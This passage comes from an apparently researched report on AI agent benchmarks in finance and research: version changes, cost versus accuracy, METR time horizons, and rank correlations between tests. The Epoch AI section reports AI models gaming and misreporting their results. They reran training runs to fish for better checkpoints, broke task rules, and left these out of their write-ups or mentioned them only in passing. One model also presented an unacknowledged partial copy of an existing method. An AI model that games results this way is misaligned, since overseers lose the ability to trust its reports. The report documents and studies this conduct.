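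| Model | Version 2 | Version 2.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.48% | 65.43% | +11.95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.59% | 67.85% | +9.26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.54% | 60.43% | +6.89 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.40% | 67.66% | +2.26 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max 0902 | 57.87% | 58.83% | +0.96 |
| Muse Spark Open | 61.34% | 60.66% | −0.68 |

The same named models were tested a few weeks apart, so a change in the test probably explains the difference in scores. The questions could have been easier or corrected, the grading more lenient, or the harness better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 9 points higher while apparently doing about the same amount of work, which is slight evidence against the harness explanation. Its cost per question went from $9.03 to $8.91, it took 33 minutes both times, and it used 6% fewer tokens. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 75% more tokens on version 2.1, so extra work may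 explain some of its gain.

Subtracting 6.9 points from every version 2.1 score would not make the scores comparable with those from version 2, because the change varied so much between models. Gemini 4 Argon led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.8 points on version 2 but trailed it by 0.2 on version 2.1. The safest way to measure recent progress among the top models is to compare them within one version. On version 2.1, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Argon by 1.8 points, less than half the 4.1-point rise in the top score between versions.

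### Cost and accuracy

In 2025, Bigeard and colleagues found a "clear logarithmic relationship" between accuracy and cost. In such a relationship, each tenfold increase in cost adds the same number of points:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(cost)

Across the 22 models in their table, b is about 12 points, and the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of cost is 0.79. Near the top, the gains shrank even faster than the formula implies, as three steps that each raised the cost roughly fourfold show. Accuracy rose 17.0 points from GPT-4.1 Mini at 7 cents to o4-mini at 29 cents, 8.6 points from o4-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet at $1.02, and 0.9 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 at $3.79.

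The November 2026 table looks very different:

| Model | Accuracy | Cost per question | Tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 0.52 million | 3 min 28 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 1.84 million | 33 min |
| Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 0.86 million | 4 min 56 s |
| Muse Ember | 63.83% | $0.06 | 0.82 million | 1 min 29 s |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 0.86 million | 37 min 38 s |

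Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 50 times as much as Inkling 2 Small and scored 0.31 points more, a gap too small to rank them by. GPT-6.2 Astra cost more than 130 times as much as Muse Ember and scored 3 points less. Among the 38 highest-ranked models, a tenfold increase in cost goes with less than 2 extra points, and the correlation is 0.35.

The link between cost and score is weak partly because the comparison includes only good models, which narrows the range of scores. The final table for version 2 allows a fairer comparison with 2025, because it gives costs for 77 models with scores from 18.50% to 65.40%. Across these models, a tenfold increase in cost is associated with a gain of about 9 points, and the correlation is 0.51. Very cheap models were still more likely to be weak in October 2026, but a buyer choosing among the leaders could learn little from the price.

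Token use doesn't explain the differences in cost either. Inkling 2 Small used two thirds more tokens than Claude Fable 5.2, but Fable cost about 45 times as much per token. In 2025, a buyer who spent more usually got a more capable model. By late 2026, some developers offered similar accuracy on this kind of research at a small fraction of their rivals' prices. This result may not carry over to other work, because a model can be unusually good at questions about company filings.

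### Professional tasks in a simulated office

The Finance Agent questions all call for a written answer based on public information, but much of a banker's work starts from a project's own files and ends with an edited spreadsheet. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses 33 simulated projects built around such files. Teams of professionals played advisers and client for 5 to 10 days, and the agent works with the emails, spreadsheets and documents they produced, an average of 166 files per project. The 480 tasks are split evenly between investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The agent can't search the web, which keeps the tests repeatable.

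The answer to many banking tasks is a single number, but the agent may have to update a whole valuation model to get it. In one of the simpler tasks, the agent must calculate the price-earnings ratio of Kenvue, a consumer health company, using the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings in a separate file. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash led with 24.0%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 23.0%. The best score on the banking tasks was 27.3%. Every model scored zero on at least 40% of its attempts, partly because more than a third of the tasks have only one or two criteria and so allow little partial credit. The models were also inconsistent. GPT-5.2 solved 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0% all eight times.

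In 2025, better models were found to make more tool calls. Vidgen and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, and found that the successful ones used 5.7 fewer tool calls on average. A persistent model may do better than one that gives up early, but for a given model and task, a long trajectory is often a sign that the agent is stuck.

Scores on APEX-Agents then rose quickly. Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 49.6% on single attempts. Gemini 4 Argon now leads Mercor's published standings with 82.4%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. These three models finished within 0.6 points of one another on the Finance Agent Benchmark. The spread on APEX-Agents is larger, but the margins of error there are 4 to 5 points, so it is only moderately strong evidence of a difference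 between the models.

The rise from 24.0% to 82.4% overstates the progress if the two figures use different measures. The 24.0%, from January, is the share of tasks completed in full. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranks models mainly by the average share of criteria met, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.5% on that measure in January. Mercor (2026) ranked models by completed tasks when it introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark in September, so the 82.4% could be either measure. The tasks changed too, and Vidgen and colleagues had published all the original tasks, with their rubrics and model answers, in January. Mercor also licenses other tasks by the same network of experts, which could help a developer prepare a model for this style of work.

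Consistency has improved along with the scores. On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra completed 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts, the best result of any model. Mercor still found runs in which a model failed to look for information it had found in another run of the same task.

Mercor's earlier test, APEX, asked for a single response. Mercor (2025) reported an average score of 67% for GPT-5, 64.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and 63.5% for Grok 4. In investment banking, the field with the lowest scores, the best score was 63.0%. On the first version of APEX-Agents, the same three models met 32.9%, 34.1% and 30.3% of the criteria, about half their APEX scores. APEX also covered medicine, and its tasks in other fields differed from those in APEX-Agents, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the agentic format from the difficulty of the work.

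### A software vendor's benchmark

FORCE-Bench covers more routine work, such as checking how much a customer owes. Of its 251 queries, 100 are about payments owed to or by a company, 126 are about the performance of listed companies, and 25 are requests for company profiles. An LLM judge scores answers from 0 to 1 on qualities such as accuracy, citations and structure. All of the benchmark's authors work for Microsoft, whose Finance Agent came first with an overall score of 0.80, against 0.67 for GPT 5.5 and 0.63 for Claude Opus 4.7.

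The conditions favoured Microsoft's product. The payment records sit in Microsoft's accounting software, which the Finance Agent was built to query. The test also used the Finance Agent's own time limits, which were 60 seconds for most queries, and the rival models ran with little or no extended reasoning. When Pauli and colleagues raised the rivals' reasoning effort, GPT 5.5's accuracy was 0.26 points lower under a 60-second limit than under a 300-second one. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 when it had more time, but scored below it under the short limit. The results are useful to someone who needs an answer from this software within a minute, but they don't show that specialised finance agents are better in general.

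### Work that models do well and work they do not

Version 2 of the Finance Agent Benchmark gives the most detailed breakdown by type of task. The figures are the best that any of the 81 models achieved in each category:

| Category | Best score |
|---|---|
| Earnings analysis | 84.8% |
| General qualitative analysis | 83.4% |
| General quantitative analysis | 81.8% |
| Market analysis | 79.7% |
| Disclosure analysis | 74.5% |
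| Adjustments | 60.5% |
| Comparables | 52.0% |
| Precedents | 49.8% |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% |

Five different models hold these first places, so no single model is this good at everything. Models do well when the filings state the facts and the question makes clear what to do with them, as in comparing how quickly Home Depot and Lowe's sell their inventory. Scores fall when the model has to make companies comparable first. For a table of comparables, it must adjust each company's value for obligations that appear only in footnotes. For precedents, it must work out what buyers paid in past takeovers relative to earnings, and the usual definition of earnings varies by industry. Financial modelling combines many such choices, and a mistake in any one carries through to the final figure.

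Short accounting tasks with clear instructions are now among language models' strongest areas. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared models with 12 licensed junior accountants on four simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark. The accountants averaged about 37%, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 was right on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under 10 minutes. Because the tasks were few and simplified, the result applies to well-defined work of moderate length, not to an accountant's whole job.

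Models do much worse on projects that take days. The 21 private equity and investment banking tasks in Sonwalkar's *DeepFinance* (2026) take a professional an average of 27.1 hours each. The model receives a request and about 19 files, some of which conflict, and experts wrote an average of 84 criteria per task. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, met only 57.6% of them. The models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs, or found evidence that should have changed the decision and then ignored it. Similarly, most of the difference between models in Wang and colleagues' BIGFINANCEBENCH arose before the arithmetic, and models in FrontierFinance did worst at choosing which companies belonged in an answer.

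An agent can get most of a project right and still fail to deliver something usable. Handshake AI, a company that trains and evaluates AI, tested models as junior bankers with a simulated inbox. Toulon's *Frontier AI models are struggling* describes the task: the agent has to find its assignment among more than 1,300 emails, build a financial model and send it to the right person before a deadline. Corrections arrive while it works, such as an instruction to replace 44.50 with 48.00. The work would take a banker 15 to 30 hours, according to *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from 商傳媒. The top three models earned about 70% on average with partial credit, but the best of them, Claude Opus 5, met the full standard on only about 11% of tasks. Many of the failures were small mistakes that people also make, such as using the wrong figure or sending the email without its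 attachment.

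## What other research tasks show

In finance, models do well when a filing states the answer and badly when a project requires a long series of judgements. Research tasks in other fields range more widely, from questions with short answers that a program can check to papers that only an expert can assess.

### Finding facts that are hard to locate

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Its 1,266 questions cover science, history, politics, entertainment and other subjects. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but have short, easily verified answers.

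A question can be hard to answer but easy to verify if it combines many vague clues. Suppose it describes a television series with five independent clues, such as a short run, and each clue fits one series in ten. Out of 100,000 series, about 10,000 fit any single clue but only one fits all five. Finding the answer may require looking through thousands of candidates, but anyone who has it can verify it by checking five facts.

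In a single completion, the model has to recall a series that fits the clues. An agent can search for candidates, discard those that fail a clue and keep searching. It can also tell when it has succeeded, because a series that fits every clue is almost certainly right. An agent can't check its answer to the Carvana question this way, because the question doesn't specify whether the expert wanted the GAAP figure or the adjusted one.

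The question writers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions. This screening lowers those systems' scores. Suppose a model always solves 30% of the draft questions, solves another 20% half the time and never solves the rest, so its true score is 40%. If the writers keep only the questions it fails on one attempt, its expected score on those questions is about 8%. Comparing a model used in the screening with a later agent therefore overstates the progress between them. The remaining questions are also a poor measure of how much browsing helped ChatGPT, since the writers excluded any it could solve either with or without browsing.

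Running the whole test is expensive, so some researchers use part of it. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* introduced a version with 120 questions, half for developing an agent and half for testing it. *BrowseMaster* (2025) used 200 random questions because of limits on its search service. If an agent's true score is 50%, the standard error is 1.4 points on the full set, 3.5 points on 200 questions and 6.5 points on the 60 test questions. Small differences between scores on such samples are therefore weak evidence that one agent is better than another. Changes to the live web make scores even harder to compare, a problem BrowseComp-Plus avoids by using a fixed set of documents.

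### Reading scientific images

VIALS, a benchmark from Handshake AI, tests how well models answer questions about scientific images. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), an independent version of the test, each model attempted 161 tasks three times, with tools for running code and inspecting images. The score, pass^3, is the share of tasks a model got right on all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 tasks, or 64%, two tasks ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

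How the models compare depends heavily on the measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% every time, against 63% for Astra. On roughly 30% of the tasks, Kimi was able to succeed but didn't do so consistently, compared with about 12% for Astra.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Models can put in very different amounts of work on the same image. In one published example, they had to find protein spot 22 on a gel, where proteins separate by size, and read its molecular weight from the scale at the side. The correct answer was 40 to 50 kilodaltons (kDa).

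- GPT-6 Astra opened the image, made an enlargement, looked at it and answered correctly. It took six turns and measured nothing.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the marks on the scale, drew reference lines, increased the contrast and calculated the weight at several points. It also answered correctly, in 18 turns.
- Grok 4.7 used grids, thresholds and reference lines over 27 turns, looked at 20 images and answered 50 to 70 kDa.

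Grok's error apparently came from measuring the annotation instead of the protein, since it justified its answer by the printed label "22" and the label's arrow. Sonnet placed the label at about 53 kDa, the tip of the arrow at 49.7 and the faint spot itself at 48.7. Taking more measurements can reduce the random error in reading a position, but it can't correct a mistake about which object to measure.

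Artificial Analysis also found that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools. This doesn't show that limiting calls would make a model more accurate, because a model with weaker vision may need several calls to get what a model with better vision gets from viewing an image once. An evaluator could test whether the number of calls affects accuracy by running the same model with different limits on its calls.

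VIALS-AA also can't show what the tools add to a single answer, because every model had them. The closest evidence is the large gain Claude models made with tools on Chartography.

### Reproducing published research

Two well-known benchmarks test whether agents can reproduce published research. CORE-Bench supplies a paper's code and data, which the agent must run to report particular results. PaperBench withholds the original code, so the agent must write its own from the paper's description, and a rubric gives credit for each part that works. In a single completion, a model could write some of the code for PaperBench but could not run or fix it, and running code is most of the task in CORE-Bench.

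*EXP-Bench* is a similar benchmark of 461 tasks from 51 AI papers. Agents such as OpenHands scored 20% to 35% on separate aspects of an experiment, like its design or the correctness of the code, but produced a complete, working experiment only 0.5% of the time. Compounding errors could explain the difference. An agent that got each of four independent parts right 27% of the time would get all four right 0.5% of the time. The agents tested are older than those now in use, so the results are weak evidence about current ability.

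*ResearchGym* (2026) requires the agent to propose hypotheses and test them in its own experiments, not just reproduce published work. In one run, an agent beat the published solution to a task from a 2025 "Spotlight" paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but agents could not do this reliably. They were impatient, managed time and computing power badly, relied on weak hypotheses and had trouble coordinating parallel experiments. Some also ran out of context. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

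### New methods with a measurable result

A benchmark can sometimes measure whether a new method works even when the research question has no known answer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents with Claude Opus 4.8 that try to train a fault, such as deception, out of another model. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the other model for about 30 minutes on one processor, checks the result on public safety benchmarks and tries again.

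Across ten kinds of fault, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents did no better when they started with people's ideas. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so it is unlikely that the agents merely exploited quirks of the original tests. The comparison with people is less certain, because the agents' lead may partly come from running more trials. If each trial also took people half an hour, they could run at most 16 one after another in eight hours.

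Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a harder test by Epoch AI. They chose a training technique that humans had recently invented, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing one.

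On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for this and excluded gains from breaking the task's rules. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models had rerun almost identical training runs and kept the best results. This can make a useless method look good, as can reporting the best of several harnesses. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. Somebody who read only the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded.

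Owen and Bye also tested models that already had the answer, much as in the supplied-document condition. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and Fable 5 received its full text in a separate run. None matched the original result. Astra came closest, with an unacknowledged partial copy of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Implementing the idea was therefore hard even when a model already had it.

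### Open-ended questions

Many research questions have no benchmark, so somebody has to judge whether the answer is convincing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., July 2026) introduced "shadow evaluations" for such questions. An agent receives the main question of a good unpublished paper, and that paper's authors assess what the agent produces. The agent can't look up or remember the answer because it isn't online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

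Kirgis and colleagues based their test on two papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. They did all the engineering themselves and each wrote a paper, but the original authors firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. The team then spent over a hundred hours reading the logs and described its findings in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

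The agents proposed some research directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them because of tests on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. In this respect, acting over many steps made the work worse. A single completion that stopped at the proposal would have kept the best ideas, though with no evidence for them.

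The agents also used feedback poorly. AI reviewers, which they could consult as they worked, raised many of the objections that the experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

Some of these failures may come from the harness. As a reader of the essay commented, the study tested models inside a harness called OpenClaw, and a different one might have managed the budget better or forced a change of direction. Kirgis and colleagues were divided on another part of the diagnosis. Some thought the agents lacked creativity, while others thought they had locked onto an early view and couldn't use criticism well.

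### METR's time horizons

The most widely cited measure of progress on checkable tasks comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. With t for the human time, a simple way to write the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of 27 hours means that a model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

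The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

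According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR needed the harder tasks because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its older set. METR had designed the older tasks to be self-contained and precisely specified, with clear criteria for success.

Reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that, across 228 tasks, those taking people 30 minutes are barely harder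 for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so raising the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger advance than raising it from 3 minutes to 30.

METR has also added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at designing tests, though. METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

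### Whether checkable answers explain the difference

These results fit the common claim that agents do much better when answers can be checked. But "checked" can mean either that a grader can score the finished work or that the agent can test its progress along the way, and a task can allow one without the other.

| Test | What decides success | What the agent can learn as it works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
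| Software tasks, Kinniment and colleagues | Automatic scoring | Whether its code runs | Horizon of up to 27 hours |
| Removing faults from models, Chen and colleagues | Public benchmarks | A score after about 30 minutes of training | Best agent methods beat 28 researchers |
| Inventing a training technique, Owen and Bye | Measured improvement | Scores that vary by chance | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
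| Open-ended AI research, Kirgis and colleagues | The original authors | Criticism from AI reviewers | Authors rejected both papers |

Epoch AI's test is the clearest exception to the claim. Its result was a measured number, so a reviewer's taste can't explain why Sol reached only 15%. Agents did much better in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, where they could try a method and see its effect after a short training run. Being able to test progress quickly may therefore matter more than having a final answer that a grader can mark, but the two studies also used different models and set very different standards. The 28 researchers worked for up to a day, whereas SDPO was one successful invention, and the comparison leaves out researchers who tried to invent something similar and failed.

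Training is another reason to expect a real difference in ability. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from a score, which is much easier to set up when a program can calculate the score. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress had sped up on three measures, which were mostly about programming and mathematics. It had not clearly sped up on WeirdML V2, a test without external tools that developers had not made a focus of such training, but Epoch AI had little early data for that test and could have missed a change.

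The graders probably also account for some of the gap. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. They also judged each paper as a whole, which is much stricter than giving partial credit. Leading machine-learning conferences reject most human submissions too. No human team attempted the same questions in six days, so the rejections don't show how far the agents fell short of people under the same conditions.

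Still, the logs show that the agents left half their budget unspent, ignored strict limits on the length of the paper and failed to act on objections from their own AI reviewers, and biased reviewers can't explain any of that. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work, but they do show some of the ways agents fail.

Using a language model as the reviewer would make larger studies affordable. *MLR-Bench* uses model reviewers with detailed rubrics on 201 open-ended machine-learning tasks. But if models judge philosophical arguments less accurately than people do, they may be least reliable as graders on the questions where experts are most needed.

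### The same agents in everyday research

Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that they can grade automatically, so even a fair measure of those tasks can give a misleading picture of ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, said the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's November figures show that this ability is uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. Engineers can normally test whether such software works, so vague standards are unlikely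 to explain these failures.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with estimates based on METR's tasks, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. For the same models, Naam finds that the horizons based on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. However, Naam converted his estimates for METR's tasks from scores on a general index of AI ability, rather than using METR's own measurements.

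An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam discusses. Suppose 15% of employees' requests are impossible or too unclear to satisfy. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must succeed on 0.80/0.85, or about 94%, of the others. In the curve above, with b = 1, the 80% horizon is normally a quarter of the 50% horizon. With the impossible requests included, it falls to a sixteenth, although the agent is no less capable. If 20% of the requests were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. Impossible requests could explain a fourfold difference or more, but they would explain all of a 33-fold difference only if they made up a particular share of the total.

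Independent evidence also points to a real shortfall. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six, which included the two highest scorers on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

An experiment could separate the effect of the graders more directly. People and agents would answer the same open-ended questions with the same time and computing budget, and experts would review the resulting papers without knowing who wrote them. The same experts would also assess solutions to tasks that a program had already marked. If they rejected many solutions that had passed the automatic checks, part of the gap would come from the experts' stricter standard. If they accepted those solutions but still preferred the human papers on the open-ended questions,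 the gap would come mainly from what agents can do.

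## Predicting agentic scores from single-answer tests

A single-answer test usually costs a few cents or less per question and is easy to repeat, while an agentic test often takes hours to run. If single-answer tests ranked models in the same order as agentic tests, evaluators could often skip the agentic ones. The evidence is mixed. Much of the disagreement comes from which models researchers compared and whether they used a test's overall score or particular questions from it.

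### Measuring whether two tests agree

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. The evaluator ranks the models on each test and takes the difference dᵢ between each model's two ranks. With n models and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, provide scores for an example. They gave ten models three long-document tests, which are single completions with the text in the prompt. They also ran the models on General AgentBench, a set of 496 tasks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. These are the averages for the five proprietary models:

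| Model | Long documents | Rank | Agentic tasks | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 1 | 32.4 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 2 | 47.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4 | 3 | 30.5 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8 | 4 | 45.0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.3 | 5 | 39.1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 22, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.10. The models' order on the long-document tests is almost no help in predicting their order on agentic tasks.

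Kendall's τ, which compares how the two tests order each pair of models, leads to the same conclusion. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) defines it as the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here the tests agree on five pairs and disagree on five, so τ is 0. A third measure, Pearson's r, uses the scores instead of the ranks, so a model with an extreme score can change it a lot.

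Five models are too few for a stable result. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, ρ rises to 0.40, and without GPT-5 it falls to −0.60. With all ten models it is 0.37. Even if two tests were unrelated, five models would give a ρ of at least 0.7 or at most −0.7 about 23% of the time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a similar instability between a safety test in which models judge stored trajectories and one in which they act as agents. With seven models, ρ was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between the two abilities, but with 18 models it was 0.02.

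The range of models matters as much as their number. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and a part specific to the test, and that these parts are independent. If general ability has variance G across the models and the specific part has variance S on both tests, the expected correlation is

r = G / (G + S)

If the specific part has a standard deviation of 6 points, S is 36. Models from several years might differ in general ability with a standard deviation of 15 points, which makes r about 0.86. For a group of similar models with a standard deviation of 3 points, r is 0.20, although the tests are the same.

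Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. In *benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. This helps explain the high figures, and an evaluator choosing between current leading models should expect much less agreement between benchmarks.

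### Weak links between overall scores

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of 12 models, from the small Devstral to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, on general and agentic tests. The general tests included MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (arithmetic) and EvalPlus (short programs). The agentic tests were SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench (command-line work) and two sets of customer-service tasks. The correlations between general and agentic scores were weak, and most were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K but did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as two models with GSM8K scores above 92.

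These results probably understate the link between general and agentic scores. The general scores come from base models, which have learned from large amounts of text but have not been further trained to follow instructions, while the agentic scores come from the finished versions. Developers differ in how much they train those versions to act as agents. Most of the MMLU and GSM8K scores also lay between 80 and 90, a narrow range that lowers the expected correlation. The developers' reports omitted some scores, so several correlations rest on fewer than 12 models, and a few could be negative by chance.

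There may also be a real trade-off between agentic ability and some other skills. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found one large component of general ability in benchmark scores and a second component of borderline statistical significance. Models that score high on the second component are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and perhaps mathematics. Among models of similar general ability, this pattern would produce negative correlations between mathematics tests and agentic ones.

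Li, Ming and colleagues tested ten models, ranging from the open GPT-OSS-120B to GPT-5. Scores on the long-document tests correlated weakly with scores on agentic tasks, especially coding and tool use. The reasoning tasks were the exception, correlating moderately with MRCR, which tests whether a model can keep track of repeated references in a long text. These tasks require calculations from figures scattered through long documents and provide no tools of their own, so they are close to the supplied-document condition.

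However, this exception depends on how the correlation is calculated. Li, Ming and colleagues correlated the "absolute" differences between pairs of models. If that means they ignored which model was ahead, a pair that the two tests rank in opposite orders can still count as agreement. Their published scores give a correlation of about 0.39 with unsigned differences, but a ρ of about −0.2. The models earned those scores while seeing the tools for every kind of task. When they did the reasoning tasks without the extra tools, ρ was 0.70. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on MRCR, scored 61.3% without the extra tools and 24.0% with them. MRCR therefore predicted the reasoning scores fairly well until the agentic setting added something that MRCR doesn't test.

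*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) compares model rankings on visual agent tasks with rankings on standard tests. Its benchmark has 1,000 multiple-choice questions from agents' work, such as where to click on a screen to complete a task. Rankings on it correlated with those on MMMU-Pro, a test of visual understanding across many academic subjects (ρ = 0.67); GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test (ρ = 0.59); and ChartQA-Pro, a test on charts (ρ = 0.44). The benchmark's 22 models, which range from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored between 28.0% and 58.5%, but these comparisons used only some of the models and only 150 to 250 questions from each standard test. On 150 questions, a model that scores 80% has a standard error of 3.3 points, so similar models can easily swap places by chance.

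AgentVQA is also a single-answer test, so these figures don't directly show how well standard tests predict agentic episodes. Gupta and colleagues made one direct comparison, with SpatialWorld, in which models act in simulated surroundings. Across 12 models, scores on AgentVQA's spatial-planning questions correlated with scores on one part of SpatialWorld (ρ = 0.895). With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.97, but even 0.65 would be a fairly strong correlation. AgentVQA's other subjects predicted SpatialWorld scores less well. A single-answer test can therefore rank agents well if it tests the skill they differ on.

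### Building questions from trajectories

Qin and colleagues built such questions for software engineering and research. Many of their 5,982 questions show a successful trajectory up to some point, and the model has to give the next plan or command. In one question, the agent has just changed some code, and the correct next step is to rerun the script that reproduced the bug. The wrong options are plans from later in the same trajectory. Base models can answer these questions because answering only requires picking an option or continuing a text.

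Scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified. But the comparison left out at least four of the original 12 models because their base versions weren't public, so the change of models could explain part of the improvement. GLM-4.5, among the best of the 12 models on SWE-bench Verified, scored zero at writing the next command in a bug-fixing trajectory. A problem with its output format is a more likely explanation than a complete lack of the skill.

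### Selecting questions from existing tests

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, looked for useful questions in tests that already exist. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect the scores of 14 models on about 44,000 questions from 19 non-agentic tests, and on four agentic benchmarks.
2. Set one model aside, and use the other 13 for fitting.
3. Rate each question in two ways. Its relevance is the size of the rank correlation between the models' results on that question and their agentic scores. Its leverage is how much it contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of results, which a technique called singular value decomposition finds.
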